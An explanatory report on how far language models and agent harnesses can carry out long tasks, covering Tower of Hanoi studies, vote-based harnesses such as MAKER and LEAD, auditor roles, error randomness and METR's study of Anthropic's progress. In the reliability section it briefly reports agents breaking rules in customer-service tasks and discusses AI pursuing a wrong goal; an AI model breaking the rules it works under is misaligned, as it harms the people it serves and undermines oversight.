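In September 2026, researchers estimated how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning. They tested it on 37 sets of tasks. In 31 of them the answer was a single token, so the model had to do all the work in one pass. They estimated that its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human working time, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes.

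The researchers warn that the tests are nearly too easy for GPT-6 Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, whereas GPT-5.5 did so on four. Fitting the usual curve to the single-token tasks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets with almost no failures gives about 9 minutes instead. The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the untested assumption of zero scores, and would be too low if the model could do some real two-hour tasks in one pass.

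GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where each lookup depends on the one before, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. These chains are a lot like following the ball, and ten links are few enough for a single pass. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the puzzles in KenKen, a similar game with arithmetic. People usually solve these puzzles by trying a number and undoing it if it doesn't work, which is hard without anywhere to write.

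Meaningless text also helped. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, the model's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, from 77%. The numbers contain no intermediate results, so the model can't use them as notes. They probably just let it do more computation in parallel.

### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, made an influential case that models only appear to reason through many steps. It treats multi-digit multiplication as a graph in which each node is a small calculation, such as multiplying two digits or adding a carry, and arrows show which earlier results each one depends on. Multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers by the school method takes four single-digit products, and a pair of four-digit numbers takes sixteen, not counting the additions.

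Merrill and Sabharwal note that GPT-4 did worse as the graphs got deeper. Dziri and colleagues argued that models were matching fragments of the graph to similar fragments from their training rather than following the procedure. This works until a problem combines the fragments in an unfamiliar way.

Later work offers a different explanation for the decline. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested newer models on another task from Dziri and colleagues, in which a model picks numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. The models could easily describe the method, and the prompt included it. Their accuracy still fell as the list grew, but it followed the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Fragment matching could produce a similar decline, so the good fit doesn't rule it out. But the fit does mean that falling accuracy alone is poor evidence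 that a model doesn't know the procedure.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The same disagreement came up again, much more publicly, in June 2025, when Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles to test models that reason before answering. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

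To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, then puts the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The rule for choosing each move is simple however many disks there are, which makes the puzzle a good test of whether a model can keep following a procedure.

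The models were all from early 2025 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. With more disks, every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero, typically at around eight. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Even when they were given the algorithm, they failed at about the same number of disks.

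### The replies and the answers to them

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments mostly measured output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks. Some models stopped early and gave length as the reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

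He also found a clear mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who can be left together. The Apple researchers had marked the models as failing on versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version of the paper that dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers. But they pointed out that the models' first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, long before the models reached any output limit. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of words turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. They had deliberately ruled out programs to test the models' own reasoning.

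Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument on the Tower of Hanoi, because a length limit that explains an unfinished answer can't explain an illegal move near the start. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, to keep each answer short. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule.

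Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and later results further weaken the Apple paper's case. Shojaee and colleagues had defended it by pointing out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved that size easily. It also reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It did worst on crossings with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was a poor predictor of difficulty.

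### Why did the models lose track?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If it had made random slips at a steady rate, its first mistake would have come at about the same move in both puzzles. So the larger puzzle must have made each move harder or led the model to approach the task differently.

*A model of errors in transformers* kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied only the number of moves the model had to write. Accuracy again collapsed, and the collapse again fitted an accumulation of small errors. These findings are compatible because a model's errors can accumulate within one puzzle and also be more frequent in a bigger one.

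The models may have failed to benefit from being given the algorithm because they already knew it, as their ability to write the program suggests. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy and looked at which single moves they got wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. This helps explain why other researchers could get models through more than a million moves by using a separate call for each move.

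On Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, the errors clustered on particular moves. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models failed on largely different moves. If the cause were a limit shared by all transformers, they should have failed on the same moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* is good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by writing out the steps. It is weak evidence that they couldn't reason, and it doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

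### Does a limit on one pass apply to an agent?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim to prove a limit that also applies to agents. In a single pass, a transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations, regardless of the tokens' content. On their computer, a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. They conclude that a model can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than a single pass performs. By their theorem, the model will unavoidably fail when a prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes n³ operations or more.

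One of their examples shows that this doesn't follow. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the standard method takes a million multiplications. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million. One pass therefore has more than enough operations for the task, even before multiplying by d.

The bigger problem is that the limit applies to each token, and an answer contains many tokens. The product of those two matrices has 10,000 entries, so the model makes at least 10,000 passes to write it. Merrill and Sabharwal's results are a much better guide to what one pass can't do, because they bound the number of sequential operations as well as the total.

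Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly, saying that "intuitively" they don't believe written reasoning overcomes the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each pass still has the same complexity. That is true, but Merrill and Sabharwal prove that repeating the same kind of pass lets a model solve problems that one pass can't. The second is that models can't generate enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct for some tasks, such as writing out all of the roughly one trillion strings of 40 zeros and ones, but the limit rises with the token budget.

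The argument is weaker still for agents, because the model doesn't have to do the computation itself. Sikka and Sikka say that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. An exact method from the 1960s needs only about 400 million operations, and an agent could write a program that uses it and run it in seconds. Some problems of this kind are too hard for every known program once they are large enough, but then people and ordinary software can't solve them either. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, which concedes much of their case about agents.

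Running a program is usually the better choice even when a model could do the work in writing. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared models with ordinary programs on formal tasks and found the models 10,000 to 350,000 times slower and much less reliable.

### Memory outside the model

Even when a model can reason in writing, its finite context window still limits what it can compute. The theorems about long chains of thought assume that the model can look back at everything it has written, which a finite window does not allow once the text outgrows it. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a model with a finite window is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device that can be in only a fixed number of conditions.

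A language model with a fixed context window is a finite-state machine, as is any computer with a fixed amount of memory. This is less restrictive than it sounds because the number of states can be enormous. A model with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens has about 10 to the power of 5 million possible windows.

Viriyasuthee also shows that a model with a finite window can imitate any Turing machine if it can freely read and rewrite an unlimited outside memory. Some common designs are weaker. An agent can't change its earlier notes if it can only split a task into a limited number of subtasks, finish each one and return to the task above it. It can handle nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, but not everything a computer can. He puts ReAct, a widely used way of alternating reasoning and tool use, in this group. A coding agent that can edit files and run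 any program it writes has far fewer restrictions.

Once an agent has such a memory, it makes more sense to ask how much work a task takes than whether it is possible. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates some of these amounts for a fixed model. One of its examples is a table in which each entry gives the number of the next entry to read. Following 100 links through a table of 1,000 entries takes 100 reads if the agent can jump straight to any entry. If it has to scroll, the next entry is on average about 333 places away, so it passes roughly 33,000 entries. A harness that sends the whole history back to the model at every step is similarly wasteful. Over 1,000 steps it sends about 500,000 records, when 1,000 would be enough if each step needs only the result of the one before.

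Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of mathematics problems. The model got fewer chains right when it solved a whole chain in one call than when it went step by step, although the single call took far less input.

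## How much do decomposition, checking and outside memory help?

A language model can follow a very long procedure without error if software splits the work into single steps and checks each one. In 2025, a system called MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. The reasoning models in Apple's study mostly failed at around eight disks.

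MAKER's model wasn't unusually capable, so the improvement came from the harness. The evidence supports the idea that better harnesses could remove the limit on long tasks when someone knows how to split the task up or when its parts are easy to check. There is much less reason to expect this for other long tasks.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. The prompt leaves out all older moves, so the context doesn't grow.

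The harness prompts the model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It discards malformed answers and those longer than 750 tokens rather than trying to repair them. Answers with muddled reasoning tended to be long, and roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

To see why voting works so well, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single competing answer. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The sequence that favours the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely, so these are the odds that the harness accepts the right move. Over s moves, the chance of no mistake at all is

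(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each vote is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99ᵏ to 1. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected mistakes | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the votes nearly always agree. A task a thousand times longer would need a five-vote lead for about a 90% chance of success.

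GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error rate than in this example, about 0.22% per move, so a lead of three was enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects a cost of $3,500 for the whole puzzle, or about a third of a cent per move. The slightly more accurate o3-mini would have cost $9,400. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 12 and cost $71,200. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled move wrong, so voting could not correct its errors.

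Splitting the task finely matters because votes count only when they match exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, answers would rarely match, and by the same theory solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### What the voting calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong vote on a move doesn't make another more likely. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because each run would have contained about 22 errors, and even if each error had a 5% chance of happening again, there would be no repeats about a third of the time.

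In the full run, errors clustered on certain moves. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong on many more moves when the harness tried to repair malformed answers, and discarding those answers reduced the number.

One move needed 18 votes to decide. In the published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the largest disk for the top one and put another disk on it. Two of these answers had the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes this way helps the right answer win, so it is cautious to assume that they all go to a single competitor.

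Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the right move only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to about 2%.

Finally, someone has to know how to split the task. MAKER's prompt gives a strategy that determines every move, and *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own summary of the work, says that MAKER "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan". In a small additional experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the models decide how to split up multiplication problems and vote on the split. With enough votes, the models solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is promising, but schools teach a way to split up multiplication,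 so the result doesn't show that models can split up tasks that have no well-known method.

### When a model keeps making the same mistake

Voting can fail on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. With 15 pieces on each side, it takes 255 moves, far fewer than the 20-disk tower. But there are a few moves that the models get wrong most of the time, and Pushkin and Abbé found that voting usually chose the wrong move in those cases.

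When the task is split completely, each call sees only the current position. If one call returns a position with a piece missing, the next call treats it as correct, so the mistake is permanent. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

The LEAD method gives the model slightly more context. It starts with several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the current move, and LEAD continues until one answer leads by three votes.

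The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle, and the average number of tokens per attempt in millions.

| Pieces per side | One move per call | With voting | LEAD | Tokens, voting | Tokens, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.1 | 43.5 |

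Voting nearly always worked with 14 or 16 pieces and never with 15 or 17, so length isn't what stopped the model. LEAD also raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76% with 13 pieces. But LEAD isn't always better than voting. Qwen3-235B solved the 14-piece puzzle every time with voting and 84% of the time with LEAD.

Starting earlier seems to help because a model that has begun correctly tends to continue correctly, the reverse of self-conditioning. With 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Without combining votes from different starting positions, o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero.

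LEAD can't undo a move it has accepted, so it prevents permanent mistakes but doesn't repair them. It also looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it can miss a mistake the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 answers will all agree on it about 42% of the time, and 70 answers only about 3% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé needed 70 answers for the 17-piece puzzle, which accounts for much of the computation it took.

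On the hardest moves Pushkin and Abbé examined, the models mostly chose a correct move but then dropped or added a piece when copying out a long row. A short program that counted the pieces and rejected boards with the wrong number would probably have caught many of these errors with much less computation. MAKER similarly rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out such tools because they wanted to study the models' own abilities, but someone who only wants the puzzle solved could use them.

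### What happens when the model has to remember

In MAKER, the harness keeps track of the state. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) leaves this to the model. Its agent calculates MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint by changing four large numbers over 64 rounds. Each round takes three tool calls, and starting and finishing the job takes four more, for a total of 196 calls. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model must give them the right numbers and rearrange the four large numbers after each round. A single wrong digit makes the fingerprint wrong.

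Pai and Xian tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, through two hosting companies. On Fireworks, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, which is probably too low because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. On Groq, only two of 73 runs finished, and both were wrong.

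The most important factor was whether the harness gave the model its own earlier reasoning with each new call. Without it, runs usually looped or stopped within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible replies didn't help, perhaps because the model had been trained with its reasoning in a particular place. So a harness can also cause a model to fail a long task that it is able to do.

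Runs that got further mostly failed because the model put the four numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated a call. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools, doing each calculation three times and returning the majority answer. Pai and Xian report that the two copies can produce a correct fingerprint, but they give no overall success rate. Arithmetic errors rarely caused the failures. Runs in which the main copy had mixed up its numbers still failed even when the researchers corrected every calculation.

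An ordinary program could store the four numbers and never mix them up. Pai and Xian suggest giving the model a tool for this but haven't tested one. They don't report what a run costs. At 2.5 to 13 seconds per step, depending on the connection, a full run would take about 8 to 42 minutes.

### Separating the worker from the checker

Most real work doesn't come with a list of steps. LongHorizon-Harness, from a team at Alibaba, has a model write the list as the work goes on. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, normally played by the same model:

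- The **manager** keeps a record of what is finished, what remains and what the agents have learned. It can't see or use the computer. It writes the next subtask and says what would count as completing it.
- The **executor** does that subtask, starting with a fresh context.
- The **auditor** inspects the result with read-only tools, without seeing the executor's reasoning. The manager marks something as finished only if the auditor found evidence for it.

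In one task, an agent in an ordinary harness noticed that a window in Wireshark, a network traffic inspector, had stopped responding, but it kept trying that window for more than 400 steps. With LongHorizon-Harness, the manager recorded which parts of the task were still missing, and later executors worked directly on those parts. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

Ma and colleagues compared the harness with simpler harnesses on three benchmarks. WeaveBench tasks require both graphical programs and the command line, Terminal-Bench tasks use only the command line, and OSWorld tasks are desktop jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

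| Test | Model | Baseline | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not given |

The WeaveBench result is the most convincing, because both systems used the same model and the executor ran in the baseline's own harness, Claude Code. But LongHorizon-Harness used more than twice as many tokens, which may explain some of the gain. The comparison also adds all three roles at once, so it doesn't show how much the auditor contributes. On OSWorld, the baseline could only use the screen, one action at a time, whereas LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line. The Opus result amounts to 12 completed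 tasks instead of seven.

The harness's effect on token use seems to depend on the model. On 17 game-related tasks from WeaveBench, it raised Qwen's average from 10.7 to 34.3 million tokens per task but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 to 11.1 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

The benefit of an auditor also depends on how accurate it is. Suppose an executor does each subtask correctly 80% of the time and tries again whenever the auditor rejects its work. Without an auditor, it would get all of ten subtasks right about 11% of the time. An auditor that catches 70% of bad results and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones raises this to about 45%. If it catches only 30% of bad results, the chance is about 17%. The models in *AgentProcessBench* tended to accept bad steps, which is a reason for concern,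 but they were reading a record of what an agent had done, whereas this auditor can inspect the files.

### Does a better harness remove the limit?

Chen and colleagues argue that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, though they consider it an open question how much each contributes to this ability. The gains from LongHorizon-Harness support their argument, but more than nine in ten OSWorld tasks remained unfinished with Qwen. The gains were smaller on several kinds of short analytical task, and some results got worse. Ma and colleagues think the harness helps less when one hard step decides the outcome, because an auditor can reject a wrong answer but can't give the model the ability to find the right one. On ShellBench, the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of harness.

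Meyerson and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that everything a model does already breaks down into simple operations on a chip, so there may be a useful way to split any task at some level between those operations and the whole. They accept that some important problems may resist this. Even if such a split exists, somebody still has to find it. In research that can be the hardest part, because working out exactly which experiments to run, and in what order, takes much of the thinking.

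Voting has a similar problem with judgement. If a model lacks research taste and usually prefers an unpromising idea, asking it a thousand times will produce a majority for that idea. Votes on open-ended work are also hard to count because two good reports almost never match word for word. Another model could decide which reports agree, but it would make mistakes of its own.

Outside memory works best when it is clear what the next step needs. A position in the Tower of Hanoi fits on one line and contains everything that matters. In an office project, a remark in an email may become important only when the agent finds a contradictory figure three weeks later. If the agent didn't save the remark to memory, an executor with a fresh context won't know to look for it.

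LongHorizon-Harness shows that a long task doesn't need a complete plan at the start if each piece can be checked along the way. The translation of Bun into Rust met this condition because the new code could be compared with the old version. Deciding whether the translation was worth doing is much harder to split into pieces, and no reference answer exists to check the decision against.

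## Do the limits shrink as models scale?

Language models are getting better at long tasks, and the gains are clearest where a program can check the result. It is less clear whether further scaling will fix unreliable work and poor judgement. The question is confusing partly because people use "scaling" to mean four different things.

### Four kinds of scaling

Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers can also train them on more data. To isolate the effect of size, researchers compare models of different sizes from one family, which share the same basic design.

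A developer can also train a model with more reinforcement learning. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect, because companies don't usually publish how much they use. The nearest substitute is to compare a model trained to reason with a similar model that wasn't.

A model can use more computing power on a task without new training if the user lets it write more reasoning or make more attempts. AISI did this when it raised the token limit in its cyberattack tests.

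Finally, people compare this year's models with last year's. Newer models usually differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and harness all at once. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates measure progress over time, so they can show that a limit is shrinking but not which of these changes caused it.

### Larger models from the same family

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models kept a correct total for more steps, but only training in reasoning stopped self-conditioning.

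Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether larger models also fail in a different way. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, or it can give different answers on different attempts. To separate the two, they gave models each question at least 30 times and used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if they are all random.

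The measure is easiest to understand for software tasks, where each test of the code passes or fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias part of (1 − p)² and a variance part of p(1 − p). Over many tests, the random share, which is the variance part divided by the total error, is roughly the chance that a random failure would disappear on another attempt. A model that always passes the same seven tests in ten and always fails the other three scores 0, while one that passes every test 70% of the time scores 0.7.

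### When are errors more random?

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The models' errors were more random on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers then compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were more random.

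This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, since a model may write more because it is already unsure. Another of their results supports that explanation. Giving models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions slightly reduced the random share of errors for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters a set of general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As size increased, errors became less random on easy questions but stayed about as random or became more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend is noisy.

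Model size had a clearer effect in an artificial task with many steps. Researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger models' average end point was closer to the target, but the scatter around that average shrank more slowly with size, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

The random share of a model's errors can rise even as random errors become less common. Suppose a larger model raises the success rate on every task from 70% to 90%. It fails a third as often, and its variance drops from 0.21 to 0.09, yet the random share of its errors rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Random failures are also easier to fix than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But averaging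 doesn't help when an agent takes an action it can't undo, because it can't make several attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes further than their evidence. Most of their tasks have a clear right answer, and they don't think training had pushed the models towards a different answer, so a consistent wrong goal had little chance to show up. The largest Qwen3 model is also probably much smaller than today's leading models. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen training goals could become the main source of error as models improve.

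### Is reliability improving?

Random failures matter a lot to someone who can't check an agent's work. A Princeton University group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan has studied whether these failures are becoming rarer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

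They use twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

Their overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

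Four of the measures concern consistency. One compares results across attempts, two compare the agent's actions and their order, and one compares the resources used, such as time and money. The measure for results gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent.

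Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. No model's results were very consistent. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.

Some parts of reliability improved more. Newer models broke fewer rules in customer service, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, they didn't get noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, which users need to know to decide what to check.

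Models trained to reason were generally more reliable than similar models without that training, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

The consistency metric could also explain this, since a small model that always fails would get a perfect score. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 60%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Yet the model has become far more useful, because its chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from 0.001% to about 8%.

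A related objection is that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only close to perfect accuracy, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are right, but someone choosing an agent should still check what share of tasks it completes on every attempt, because a consistency score alone doesn't measure that.

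OpenAI's figures from real work suggest that its agents have improved much more on long tasks than at finishing short ones reliably, which fits the Princeton study's main finding. The newest models may be getting more consistent, though. GPT-6 Astra mostly succeeded on the same business tasks each time. The Princeton study didn't include that model and used different tasks, so it isn't clear whether the trend has changed.

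### METR's study of Anthropic

Since October 2025, scores on a benchmark index for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main finding of a report METR published on 5 November 2026, as quoted by thezvi. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff.

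METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

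The study measures change over time, so it combines the effects of everything Anthropic changed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but its growth didn't speed up. METR's researchers guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. They think other causes played a large part in late 2025.

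The evidence for the 80% figure is hard to assess. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about model use, partly for its sample size and framing.

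METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the omissions, including how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

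METR also warns that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. A 1.9-fold acceleration on this index is evidence that models are improving faster at easily verified tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can run an office project.

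### AI or money?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Naam adds that, judging by its released models, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies.

This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data, and Xataka mentions hiring as another possible cause. The explanations may overlap. If Anthropic pays for more work by its own agents, an economist could count that as higher spending, while METR could count it as a contribution from AI.

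If more money is the main cause, progress should slow when budgets grow more slowly. If AI is doing more of the research, better models could help produce still better ones, even on a steady budget.

### Why the limits might keep shrinking

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

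thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from fully automating its own improvement. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations depend on AI taking over the remaining parts of research as quickly as it took over the earlier ones.

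In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a different reason for optimism. She points out that a month-long project is much easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging, and that people nearly always divide projects that take years. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might be able to split a project of any size into tasks that other agents could finish.

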